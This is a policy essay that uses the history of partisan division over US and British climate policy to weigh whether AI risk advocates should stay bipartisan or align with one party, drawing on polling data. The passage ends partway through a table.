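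Erlandson thought the tax's original design was excellent because it was simple, raised a lot of money, spread the cost evenly among regions and encouraged people to use less energy. She thought exemptions ruined it. The Treasury agreed to exempt ethanol, a fuel made from corn, to please senators from farm states, although the Senate had just rejected two amendments to do the same. This showed everyone that the administration would yield to pressure. Aluminum makers, farmers and utilities with hydroelectric dams then asked for exemptions too. Each concession reduced the revenue and the environmental benefit, which were the two reasons for the tax.

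Industry quickly organized against the tax. In April the National Association of Manufacturers formed a coalition that grew to more than 1,000 members, and its chairman claimed that the tax would eliminate as many as 600,000 jobs. The American Petroleum Institute pledged nearly $5 million to defeat the tax. Opponents concentrated on energy-producing states, where they ran television advertisements and held rallies.

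The House passed the budget with the tax in it by 219 votes to 213. Charles Stenholm, a Texas Democrat, later said he had voted for the tax "because I knew it would never become law". In the Senate Finance Committee, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by only eleven to nine, and the Republicans were solidly opposed to the budget because they thought it raised too many taxes, so a single Democrat could block it. David Boren of Oklahoma, another energy-producing state, did so, and the committee replaced the energy tax with a gasoline tax of 4.3 cents per gallon.

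Erlandson's history supports Heninger's claim that the tax was flawed, but not the suggestion that climate advocates could have avoided the defeat by proposing a better policy. A Democrat from a coal state stood in the way of the better policy. Democrats also obtained some of the most damaging concessions, and a Democrat finally stopped the tax.

The tax may still have contributed to the partisan split. House Democrats who supported it took a risk for a policy that never took effect, and it hurt some of them in the November 1994 elections. Republicans won the House in those elections for the first time in forty years, which suggested that opposing an energy tax could help win votes. But they also campaigned on other issues, and the National Rifle Association was mobilizing voters angry about a ban on assault weapons. Clinton had presented the energy tax mainly as a way to reduce the deficit,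 so many voters may have seen the dispute as a tax fight with little connection to climate change.

### The Kyoto Protocol

Five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had unanimously opposed any treaty that limited American emissions but not those of developing countries. Byrd, who had stood in the way of a carbon tax, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored the resolution, known as Byrd-Hagel.

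The governments at Kyoto agreed to do what the Senate had warned against. The talks nearly collapsed, and Gore flew to Japan to help save them. The treaty set binding emissions limits for developed countries, which had produced most emissions until then, and none for developing countries. Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, where ratification would have needed a two-thirds majority. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not carry it out.

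Heninger is unsure whether the Senate gave American negotiators too little room to negotiate or the administration ignored a clear warning. Either way, it was unclear whether any treaty could have satisfied both the Senate and the developing countries, which had contributed much less to climate change and wanted their economies to grow.

Kyoto is nevertheless the better example for Heninger's argument. Krosnick and colleagues found that the gap between strong partisans widened while the administration was promoting the treaty. The campaign put a great deal of political effort into a treaty with almost no chance of ratification, and it gave the public one of its first chances to learn which party was on which side. But every Democratic senator who voted on the Byrd-Hagel resolution voted for it. The treaty's flaws explain why it failed, but not why Democratic and Republican voters reacted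 to it so differently.

### Whether a clash with the industry was unavoidable

Even a well-designed climate policy with support in both parties would have reduced sales of coal and oil, and the companies that sold them would have fought it. This suggests a different explanation from Heninger's. It may be that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies wanted incompatible things, and both were strong enough to find powerful political allies. On this account, the conflict came in the 1990s because that was when the government first proposed policies that could seriously reduce the industry's profits.

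The dates fit this view, since Republicans accepted the cheap agreements of the 1980s and early 1990s, and organized opposition grew when the energy tax and Kyoto threatened to impose real costs. On this view, a Republican counterpart to Gore would have faced the same industry campaign and might have lost a primary.

But a fight with an industry doesn't have to become partisan. Byrd and Boren were Democrats who defended their states' interests, and before the 1990s fossil fuel companies did not strongly favor Republicans. Climate policy could have divided coal and oil states from the rest of the country, with members of both parties on each side. The rival explanation must also explain why the industry settled on one party. The most likely reasons are that Republicans were already friendlier to business and stronger in the oil states, neither of which depended on anything climate advocates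 had done.

Heninger's main evidence that the split was avoidable comes from other issues and other countries. According to AI Impacts, a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues found that two tied for the widest party gap: government health care and whether to prioritize the environment over energy development. Growing polarization in American politics can't be the whole explanation, because it should have affected other issues just as much.

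The seven countries with no significant divide over climate in Pew's 2021 survey were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Among 14 countries with data on both subjects, the divide over climate was not correlated with how much conflict people saw between parties in general. France and South Korea had intense party conflict, but little of it concerned the climate. In France's 2022 election, for example, both Emmanuel Macron and the far-right leader Marine Le Pen wanted the country to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

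Pew asked how willing people were to change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. A person can be willing to drive less and still oppose a carbon tax, so agreement on this question does not guarantee agreement on policy. Where the survey found a left-right divide, people on the left were usually more willing, which suggests that the issue leans left to some extent even without the influence of American politicians.

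The list of countries also supports the rival explanation. Six of the seven produce very little oil, gas or coal, so they have no large domestic industry to fight climate policy. They differ from the United States in many other ways, and seven countries are too few to show which difference matters. These countries therefore can't show what would have happened if American advocates had chosen their allies differently while the fossil fuel industry stayed the same size. Britain, which has a substantial oil and gas industry, is a better comparison.

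### Britain's Climate Change Act

British campaigners did almost exactly what Heninger thinks American ones should have done. In early 2005, two members of Friends of the Earth, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, drafted a climate bill. Three prominent members of Parliament, one each from Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, introduced it together that July. Friends of the Earth promoted the bill with a campaign called the Big Ask, which won support from more than 100 other organizations and 412 MPs, well over half the House of Commons. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) describes what followed.

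The Labour government did not want the law, but David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, did. His party had lost three elections in a row, and he was trying to improve its image, including by being photographed with huskies in the Arctic. In September 2006 Cameron backed the Big Ask and published his own draft bill, then pressed the prime minister, Tony Blair, about it in Parliament. A former aide remembers David Miliband, the environment secretary, saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. The government announced its own bill that November.

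The resulting Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legally binding target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050. It also requires governments to set "carbon budgets" twelve years in advance, each limiting the country's total emissions over a five-year period. An independent committee advises on the limits, but ministers decide how to meet them. In the final vote, 131 Conservatives supported the Act and five opposed it. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government strengthened the target to net zero, meaning the country would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

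Competition between the parties moved climate policy forward in Britain, and campaigners had made this easier by involving every party in the bill. They were also lucky. David Cameron became Conservative leader five months after the bill appeared and had his own reasons for supporting it. Britain had also closed most of its coal mines by then, so the law threatened fewer jobs than a similar law would have in West Virginia.

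The agreement did not last, and on October 2, 2025, the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act if they won the next election. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blames the Act for raising energy bills and driving industry out of the country, and promises an energy strategy that puts low prices first. May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*).

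The Conservative Party has since gone further than the pledge. In June 2026 the Commons voted on the country's seventh carbon budget, which covers the years around 2040. All 264 Labour MPs who voted supported it, and all 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it (TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026)). The following month Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said that anyone who still believed in net zero targets could not stand for the party at the next election (quoted from the Telegraph in Barber's *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026)). In September Parliament's agenda included a motion from Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, to repeal the Act (UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026)).

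Heninger's report counted the British Conservatives as a party that had continued to support environmentalism, but that is no longer true. In 2008, 96% of the Conservative MPs who voted supported the Climate Change Act. In 2026, none of the Conservative MPs who voted supported a carbon budget set under it. These votes don't show that the British public has divided too, though in the United States Congress divided before the public did.

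The reversal was abrupt and leaders chose it, so it doesn't prove that the split was inevitable in either country. Claire Coutinho wrote of her government's "unwavering commitment" to its climate targets when she was the Conservative energy secretary, then attacked the Act about 18 months later. That fits Heninger's view that individual decisions matter. But politicians made those decisions, and British campaigners who had worked with every party could not prevent them. Like American Republicans in 2010, the Conservatives had a rival on their right that could punish them for supporting climate policy. That rival, Reform UK, was leading the polls and had already promised to abandon net zero.

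Having allies in every party still won British campaigners a major law that both main parties supported for about 17 years. American climate advocates never had a comparable period of support from both parties.

### Deals in Washington without public support

Skocpol criticizes American advocates for a different mistake. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), the alliance of large companies and environmental groups behind cap and trade, expected its member companies to secure the Republican votes its plan needed. Skocpol told a symposium in February 2013 that USCAP had concentrated on making deals in Congress instead of energizing its supporters (Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*). Insiders wrote the legislation, while pollsters and advertisers tried to create a general mood of approval.

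This is nearly the opposite of Heninger's complaint, because USCAP did look for Republican allies. It courted McCain and Lindsey Graham, a senator from South Carolina, hoping they would make it safe for other Republicans to follow. No Republican senator supported the bill in the end. Heninger could reply that the effort came fifteen years too late, though nobody can test that. The failure shows that a few Republican allies don't help much if their party's primary voters object.

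David Roberts, a writer at Grist, agreed with most of Skocpol's criticism. USCAP's backers saw the Republicans as the party of business and expected them to follow large companies, but conservative activists and donors had become more influential. Environmental groups also relied on national polls in which most people favored clean energy. Those people did not go to public meetings or write to Congress, while the Tea Party's supporters did both. Roberts thought the groups made a serious mistake by relaxing in the summer of 2009, after the House passed the bill.

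Roberts also thought Skocpol was too hard on the climate advocates. In 2006 and 2007, when USCAP was forming, many people expected politics to become more moderate, and few foresaw the Tea Party. If the recession had come at another time, or if the Senate had needed only a simple majority, the bill might have passed and people would now be praising USCAP's strategy.

Joe Romm, a blogger at the Democratic-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, insisted that the bill had 51 supporters in the Senate. He thought Obama could have pushed Congress to use a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. Skocpol replied in Grist that there was no evidence for this. In April 2009, more than two dozen Democrats had voted for a Republican measure that ruled out using the procedure for climate legislation. Their votes suggest a simple majority would have been hard to reach too.

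Other critics defended the plan or blamed the opposition. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups behind USCAP, argued that a defeat sometimes results from poor execution rather than a bad plan. Mary Anne Hitt of the Sierra Club blamed the coal lobby. Larry Schweiger, who led the National Wildlife Federation, said he had known in 2010 that the time wasn't right, but that climate action was too urgent to delay.

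Skocpol's account of what USCAP neglected is convincing, and the 1993 energy tax followed a similar course. As exemptions accumulated, large environmental groups decided that their local activists would not be eager to fight for the tax, and left the work to lobbyists in Washington. Erlandson thought the most important failure was that Clinton never explained to the public what the country would gain. In Britain, by contrast, Friends of the Earth built public support before the government had agreed to a bill.

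It is less certain that more public support would have saved the American bill. Local pressure might have persuaded some reluctant Democrats from coal and manufacturing states, but it would have done little to persuade Republicans who feared their own primary voters. Skocpol herself regards the Republican Party's move to the right as the main obstacle.

Skocpol proposed building alliances with unions, churches and community groups, and returning most of the money from a carbon tax or cap to citizens as an annual check. Many families had not had a real raise in decades and would notice even a small increase in their bills. At a Harvard event, a supporter of carbon pricing called an extra $25 a month for electricity a modest cost. Skocpol took this as a sign of how little some advocates understood about other people's budgets.

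Checks would give ordinary people a reason to defend the policy, but there was only weak evidence that they would have won over conservatives in 2010. Mike Tidwell, who ran a climate group in the Chesapeake region, told the symposium that conservative farmers in Nebraska understood the idea and liked it. But Bob Inglis had also proposed returning the money from a carbon tax, and he still lost his 2010 primary.

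## Whether AI risk advocates should avoid taking a side

Heninger studied the partisan split over climate change as a warning to people who work on AI risk, who disagree about how to act on it. Some want to keep both parties friendly by staying silent on other political subjects. Others expect AI to divide the parties anyway and would rather join the left, which already wants to regulate large companies. Still others think the most important fights over AI are within each party.

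Much of this disagreement depends on how badly partisanship damaged climate policy. If it did little harm, AI risk advocates have less reason to turn down a powerful ally for the sake of neutrality.

### The case for staying bipartisan

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, imagines an astronomer who finds that an asteroid has about an even chance of hitting Earth in 2035. The astronomer testifies to Congress and founds an institute to deflect the asteroid, but also posts constantly about zoning reform. People would begin to doubt the threat, since anyone who believed in it should have no attention to spare for zoning. The essay argues that people who warn about AI destroying humanity invite the same doubt when they comment on housing, the Middle East or campus culture.

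Advocates can't avoid politics altogether, because regulating rich companies and signing treaties with rival countries are political acts. The essay recommends that they avoid "hobby politics", meaning every political subject that AI safety doesn't require them to address. Safety organizations would take no position on those subjects, and people in public roles would mostly keep their other causes to themselves. Advocates would also have to seek out champions on both the left and the right, because a message with universal appeal doesn't keep an issue from becoming partisan. The parties divided over climate change even though campaigners talked about polar bears and everyone's children.

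The climate evidence supports the advice to have champions in every party better than the advice to avoid mission creep. Such champions helped British campaigners win a climate law that both main parties supported for years, while mission creep probably did little to start the partisan split in the United States.

Other supporters of bipartisanship advise advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties and to brief both parties regularly. Some also recommend staying neutral toward AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as biased software, because conservatives tend to see it as left-wing.

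Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, thinks Democrats had already pushed Republicans away by attaching other causes to AI. His *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written just after the 2024 election, criticizes the Biden administration's guidance on managing AI risks. The guidance recommended that companies consult environmental groups, among many others, about balancing civil liberties, equity, the planet and the economy before releasing or using AI. Ball argued that such documents made AI safety look like a progressive cultural cause, which led some Republicans to want to close the government's AI Safety Institute. He thought Republicans might take the gravest dangers more seriously than Democrats had if advocates separated those dangers from everything else.

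Ball called this an opportunity, not a prediction, and the record since then is mixed. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) describe a December 2025 order in which Trump told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. The order was an attempt at *preemption*, the use of a federal law or order to block states from making their own rules. But by mid-2026 the administration was also controlling some advanced models itself. Leicht, in *The Flood*, calls the result "a licensing regime by executive fiat", harsh at some times and lax at others.

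Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, proposes reaching both parties through many separate groups instead of one neutral movement. A free-market conservative and a left-wing populist might both support rules for the most dangerous AI, but neither wants to hear the case from a group with ties to the other side. To get 60 votes in the Senate, a bill's supporters need arguments that very different senators can repeat to their own voters. Separate groups would sometimes contradict each other in public, a drawback Leicht accepts. The research on in-group and out-group cues gives the idea some support.

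### The case for joining the left

Many people who work on AI risk come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. Some in the movement think it is contradictory to expect AI to transform nearly all of society and also hope that careful wording will keep it out of party politics. They argue that AI's promoters have already sided with the right, so opposition will form on the left, where people distrust big business and favor regulation. They expect that if AI risk advocates stay away, another movement will lead that opposition without them.

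A commenter on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* thinks avoiding the left has already done damage. Many people who worried about AI took jobs at the companies building it, and the commenter believes they would have been warier of the profit motive if they had been on the left. The companies then raced each other and worked with the government. The commenter also sees few potential allies on the right, because "beat China" is an argument for building AI faster.

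The November 2026 midterm elections suggest this side could win. Democrats took both chambers of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped them.

But AI risk advocates would have little influence in such a coalition. Environmental groups and labor unions have more members and lobbyists, so they would probably win any dispute over priorities. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it from raising utility bills. Shakeel Hashim notes in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* that the bill never defines "safe". Sanders spoke at length about the danger to humanity when he announced it, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes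 and electricity costs.

Hashim still thinks joining the populists may be the only way to get the most serious risks considered at all, because careful technical regulation looks even less likely to pass. A reader replied that advocates should earn more influence by helping with causes the populist left cares about. On this view, Sanders can persuade people about extinction because he also talks about the environment, so nobody suspects him of advertising the industry's products. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives the opposite advice. Each could be right about a different audience, since a position on electricity bills may win a union member's trust but lose a conservative's.

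Another difficulty is that much of the left doubts AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow calling AI "just a word guessing program" and treats Sanders as an exception. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, agrees that the left risks losing the argument but thinks progressives could lead it if they settled on a clear account of AI. Climate scientists didn't have this problem with Al Gore, who accepted their main claim before they became allies.

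Some Democrats also doubt that attacking technology companies wins votes. Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* discusses a report in which Dave Vorland, a former Biden official, argues that this approach lost the party both working-class voters and young men. He cites November 2025 polling in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" scored -2. Vorland works for a center-left group allied with the industry, and the Democrats' victory a year later makes his warning less convincing.

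### Divisions inside both parties

Party may be a poor guide to where people stand on AI policy. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people shaping that policy into six groups. The "Tech Right" wants light regulation, and the "AI Safety" group wants binding rules for the most advanced models. The other four are ethics researchers, left-wing populists, pro-Trump populists, and pragmatists who work on the text of bills. Both populist groups oppose the Tech Right on data centers. In November 2026, voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

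Candidates did not divide neatly by party either. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania supported a pause on new data centers. Axios also asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders' call to halt the development of AI that humans can't control, and none endorsed it.

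The Democrats' division over AI is partly about business. In January 2026, advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI were too close to technology companies (Axios, *Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). Republicans have a similar dispute, and Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that some of Trump's prominent allies opposed his support for the industry. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist was surprised to agree with a socialist and concluded that the real conflict is between citizens and "the systems built to control them".

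A commenter on the asteroid essay expects a different division, between nationalists and internationalists. A nationalist who fears advanced AI might want to keep chips from China and make sure the United States controls the technology first, while an internationalist might want a treaty with China. This disagreement would divide the AI risk policy community itself (the researchers, advocates, funders and government staff who work on reducing AI risk). The nationalist approach already has Republican support. Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, sponsored a bill with a House colleague to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

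Both parties are divided over AI, but the climate case shows these divisions may not last. Democrats from coal and oil states resisted climate policy in the 1990s, but climate still became a partisan issue. Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Scherer, who thinks Trump's hostility to regulating AI is already speeding up a realignment.

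Members of a populist alliance also may not care about AI risk. Someone who votes against a data center because of noise or electricity prices may not object if the company builds it two counties away. Such votes can slow the industry, but they don't show that people want government tests of dangerous models.

### What partisanship cost climate policy

Siding with one party is easier to defend if a partisan movement can still get results. Heninger thinks the partisan split was bad for environmentalism, and compares public opinion, legislation and presidential decisions before and after it.

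In 1990, over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans said the country spent too little on the environment. Over the next twenty years, support for more spending fell steeply among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats, so overall support declined. National opinion on four Gallup questions about global warming was roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. Partisan conflict also does not seem to have drawn more attention to most environmental problems. The frequency of "acid rain", "deforestation" and "endangered species" in books peaked around the early 1990s and then fell. Only "climate change" grew again, from the mid-2000s.

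Heninger also counted major environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found that Congress passed more of them from the 1960s through the 1980s than in earlier or later decades. The Senate also unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s but did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

Congress may have passed fewer environmental laws for reasons besides partisanship. The early laws on air and water gave agencies powers they could keep using, so Congress had less need for new laws. Congress may also have dealt with the easier problems first, and growing polarization has made it harder to pass laws on many subjects. A count of laws gives a modest amendment the same weight as a program worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

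The opinion figures can't show what people would have thought without a partisan split. But the evidence for climate change became much stronger during these years, which might have been expected to raise concern. Opinion stayed flat, so the split may have prevented that increase.

Heninger's evidence is strongest on presidential decisions. When one party supports a policy and the other opposes it, each new president can reverse it.

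| Policy | Adopted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Clinton's administration signs it, 1998 | Bush abandons it, 2001 |
| Paris climate agreement | Obama joins, 2016 | Trump announces withdrawal, 2017 |
| Paris climate agreement, second time | Biden rejoins, 2021 | Trump orders withdrawal, 2025 |
| Executive order on AI safety | Biden signs it, 2023 | Trump revokes it, 2025 |

The last row shows that AI policy has already had one reversal of this kind. Biden's order, which lasted less than fifteen months, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Its defenders say it made such testing more prominent at AI companies, an effect that may have outlasted the order. Its critics in the AI risk policy community say advocates were careless to push for an order that only one party supported, because they needed later laws to give it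 force.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is the best evidence that one party can pass ambitious climate policy alone. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50-50 tie in the Senate. Democrats used the budget procedure that Joe Romm had recommended for cap and trade. That procedure covers only taxes and spending, so the law mainly paid people and companies to reduce emissions rather than capping them. It did this through tax credits for wind and solar farms, batteries, electric cars and other technology.

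Many of the credits had no overall limit, so the climate measures could cost far more than the original estimate of $369 billion. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, cites estimates as high as a trillion dollars or more. It credits the law's good design to organizations that had spent years developing policies and building relationships with politicians, staff and donors. By this account, advocates who work mainly with one party can still achieve a lot if they are ready when it wins.

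Supporters hoped the money would also create Republican defenders. Much of the factory investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal all the energy credits. But a budget bill to end many of the credits passed the Senate after Vice President JD Vance broke another 50-50 tie, and only two Republicans voted against it in the final House vote in July 2025.

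The new law ended the credit for electric cars that September and the credit for home solar panels at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, developers of wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 2026 or have their projects running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and energy storage lasted much longer. Local investment may therefore have saved part of the 2022 law, but it did not save the parts most closely associated with Democrats.

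The rollbacks continued in February 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and trucks. A Democratic president could try to restore the finding, but companies planning a factory or a new engine would still have to guess who will win the next election.

The Inflation Reduction Act was still worth passing. In three years it paid for solar farms and factories that will operate for decades, whatever Congress does next. The alternative in 2022 was probably no large climate law, since no Republican would vote for this one. Waiting for the parties to agree also has drawbacks, which Heninger's comparison tends to leave out.

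### Whether cheap clean energy made the split less important

Some people who follow both issues think the climate analogy exaggerates the harm of partisanship. They point out that climate change divides the parties much less in most other countries, and that clean energy spread quickly even in the United States. According to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, by which time solar power was cheaper than coal. Texas, where Republicans have long controlled the state government, produces more wind power than any other state, and landowners can rent space to wind companies whatever their politics.

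Much of this progress came from abroad, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, written in 2026 by someone with a long career in climate work. China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. Its construction program is a large part of why researchers have dropped some of the worst warming scenarios.

But governments helped to make clean energy cheap. Germany and China subsidized solar power heavily, and Congress created American tax credits for wind in 1992 and expanded those for solar in 2005, both times under Republican presidents. Prices therefore fell partly because of policies that began before the split, had support in both American parties, or came from countries without the same divide. A partisan country can benefit from agreement in other countries, but its own partisanship may still do harm.

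For AI, the important question is whether the safe product will also become the cheap one. According to the 2023 essay, this is unlikely, because companies will probably always find it cheaper or faster to skip some precautions. If that is right, AI risk advocates will depend on laws more than climate advocates did, and a party that blocks those laws could do more damage. But if researchers find cheap safety methods that also make AI more useful, companies will adopt them for commercial reasons, and the parties' positions will matter less.

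Other countries are also less likely to make up for American inaction on AI than on climate. Solar panels made in China can reduce American emissions, but Chinese safety rules can't make an American company test its models. Foreign governments could impose conditions on American companies that want to sell in their markets, though these would have little effect on models that a company uses only internally.

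### Where AI and climate change differ as political issues

Climate policy threatened an industry concentrated in particular states, many of which were already becoming more Republican. The leading American AI companies are mostly in California, a Democratic state, and their data centers are spread across states of both parties. Republicans therefore have less reason to defend the industry as a local employer. Many people in the AI industry also acknowledge serious dangers, which the fossil fuel industry rarely did for much of the climate debate.

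A divided industry offers only limited protection against partisanship, however. The partisan split over climate kept widening after BP, Shell and other large companies left the campaign. The remaining companies and donors can be enough to keep a campaign going.

AI policy will probably involve fewer companies and less spending than climate policy. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the world's billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI developers and perhaps a dozen or two countries that matter. According to the 2023 essay, safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. That may be true of testing, but a long pause in development would cost companies far more in lost sales. AI could also bring medical and scientific advances, which makes it harder to argue for restraint than if the technology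 only saved money.

The remedies for AI risk may fit the two parties' values more evenly than those for climate change. As *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* puts it, "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing. If solution aversion is real, a conservative who first hears about export controls may believe in the danger more readily than one who first hears about a new federal agency. But the two remedies can conflict, because someone who wants to beat China may oppose any rule that slows American companies, including one that makes their models safer.

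It is also unclear how deep the parties' views on technology are. In an article summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Nathan Sanders and Schneier say that Republican doubts about regulation and Democratic concern about corporate power reflect the parties' historical positions. Scherer remembers Democrats courting Google while Republicans complained about censorship and concentrated power. Both accounts have some truth, because the parties had different objections to technology companies. If the parties' loyalties could change within a few years, they may change again, so advocates should be careful about treating either party as a permanent ally.

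Evidence about AI risk is harder to agree on than evidence about climate change. Scientists can measure the Earth's temperature, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control, so people can doubt the danger without rejecting an established scientific record. This could slow a partisan split by leaving opinion unsettled, or it could leave voters with little to judge by except what their party says.

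### Whether a policy that lasts one presidency is enough

Climate change gets worse over decades, so a law that lasts only until the next president takes office can't solve it. Dangerous AI could arrive much faster, in which case a temporary law might cover the years that matter. How much support a law needs therefore depends partly on how long it has to last.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year if nobody regulates it. A strong law that only one party supports cuts this to 0.2%, but the other party repeals it after four years. A weaker law that both parties accept cuts the risk only to 0.4%, but it stays in force. The approximate risk over eight years is:

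- strong law, repealed after four years: 4 × 0.2% + 4 × 1% = 4.8%
- weaker law, still in force after eight years: 8 × 0.4% = 3.2%

The weaker law is better here, and would remain so as long as it kept the yearly risk below 0.6%. But if all the danger came in the first four years, the strong law would be better, because the total risk would be 0.8% under the strong law and 1.6% under the weaker one.

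Partisan laws sometimes survive. An attempt to repeal Obama's health law failed in 2017 when three Republican senators, including McCain, voted no. By then millions of people stood to lose their health insurance. A law requiring tests of AI models would have no such group to defend it, because people wouldn't notice a disaster it prevented.

Timing also limits what an alliance with the left could achieve. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 gives Trump "an opposition Congress for the final two years of his term" (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Until January 2029, a federal law on AI will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, and Democrats can't reach that majority alone. States under Democratic control can act sooner, unless federal preemption stops them.

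People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years have the most urgent need for Republican votes at the federal level. A purely Democratic strategy makes more sense for someone who expects Democrats to win the presidency and Congress in 2028 and the most dangerous period to fall in the few years after that. If the danger lasts longer, any law Democrats pass will eventually have to survive a Republican government.

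## Warning signs in polls and in what party leaders say about AI

In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said AI is bad for society, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The same month, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). These national figures can't show whether AI is becoming a partisan issue.

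Four other signs would give an earlier warning:

1. The party gap on AI widens.
2. The gap is wider among people who follow politics than among people who don't.
3. The public comes to trust one party more than the other on AI, which political scientists call *issue ownership*.
4. Party leaders' statements about AI line up by party.

As of late 2026, the first warning sign has probably begun to appear. Pollsters haven't published the figures needed to check the second, and they disagree about the third. The fourth applies to a few famous politicians but not yet to either party as a whole.

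### The party gap on regulation

The simplest way to track the party gap is to ask the same question repeatedly. Navigator Research, a polling project with many advisers from progressive groups and labor unions, has asked twice whether AI needs more regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports the first result, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports the second.

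| Want more regulation of AI | December 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 63% | 74% | +11 |
| Independents | 52% | 56% | +4 |
| Republicans | 59% | 61% | +2 |
| Party gap | 4 points | 13 points | +9 |

The gap widened only because Democrats moved further toward regulation than Republicans did. Republicans also moved slightly toward it, so there is no sign here of the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe. Democrats also accounted for most of the widening on Gallup's question about the effects of global warming between 1998 and 2008.

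The increase could still be mostly chance, because it is calculated from four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If each survey included about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, the margin of error on the increase would be a little over 9 points, about the size of the increase. Navigator's political ties matter less here, because a slant in its samples or wording would probably affect both surveys.

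Opinion about AI also moves quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports net favorability, the share of people who view AI favorably minus the share who view it unfavorably. Among Republicans it was +17 in December 2025, -1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. The 16-point rise from September to October only returned Republicans to roughly where they were ten months earlier, but it would have looked like a sudden partisan shift to someone who compared only those two months. A widening gap between the parties is more convincing if it lasts for several surveys and more than one pollster finds it.

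### Comparing AI with climate change in 1997

Navigator's 13 points are not directly comparable to the figures from the autumn of 1997, when the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on whether global warming was happening grew from 5 points to 18. The 1997 question measured belief in a problem, while Navigator's measures support for a remedy. A Republican may think AI is very dangerous and still expect regulators to make things worse, and a Democrat who has never worried about losing control of AI may want rules on deepfakes. Answers to Navigator's question also depend on how much regulation people think already exists. And the 1997 figures describe strong partisans, who are usually further apart than other members of their parties.

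Democrats and Republicans differed by 24 points in September 2026 on whether the risks of AI are very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. Two months earlier, however, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found almost no difference between the parties in the share who thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

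Both results can be right, because most people in each party may see some risk while Democrats are more likely to choose the strongest answer. Opinion may also have changed between July and September, when Trump began dismissing the danger. Only repeating one of the surveys could tell these explanations apart.

The partisan gap differs on other questions. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a poll with questions about protecting the public interest and working with other countries.

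| Question, all from 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
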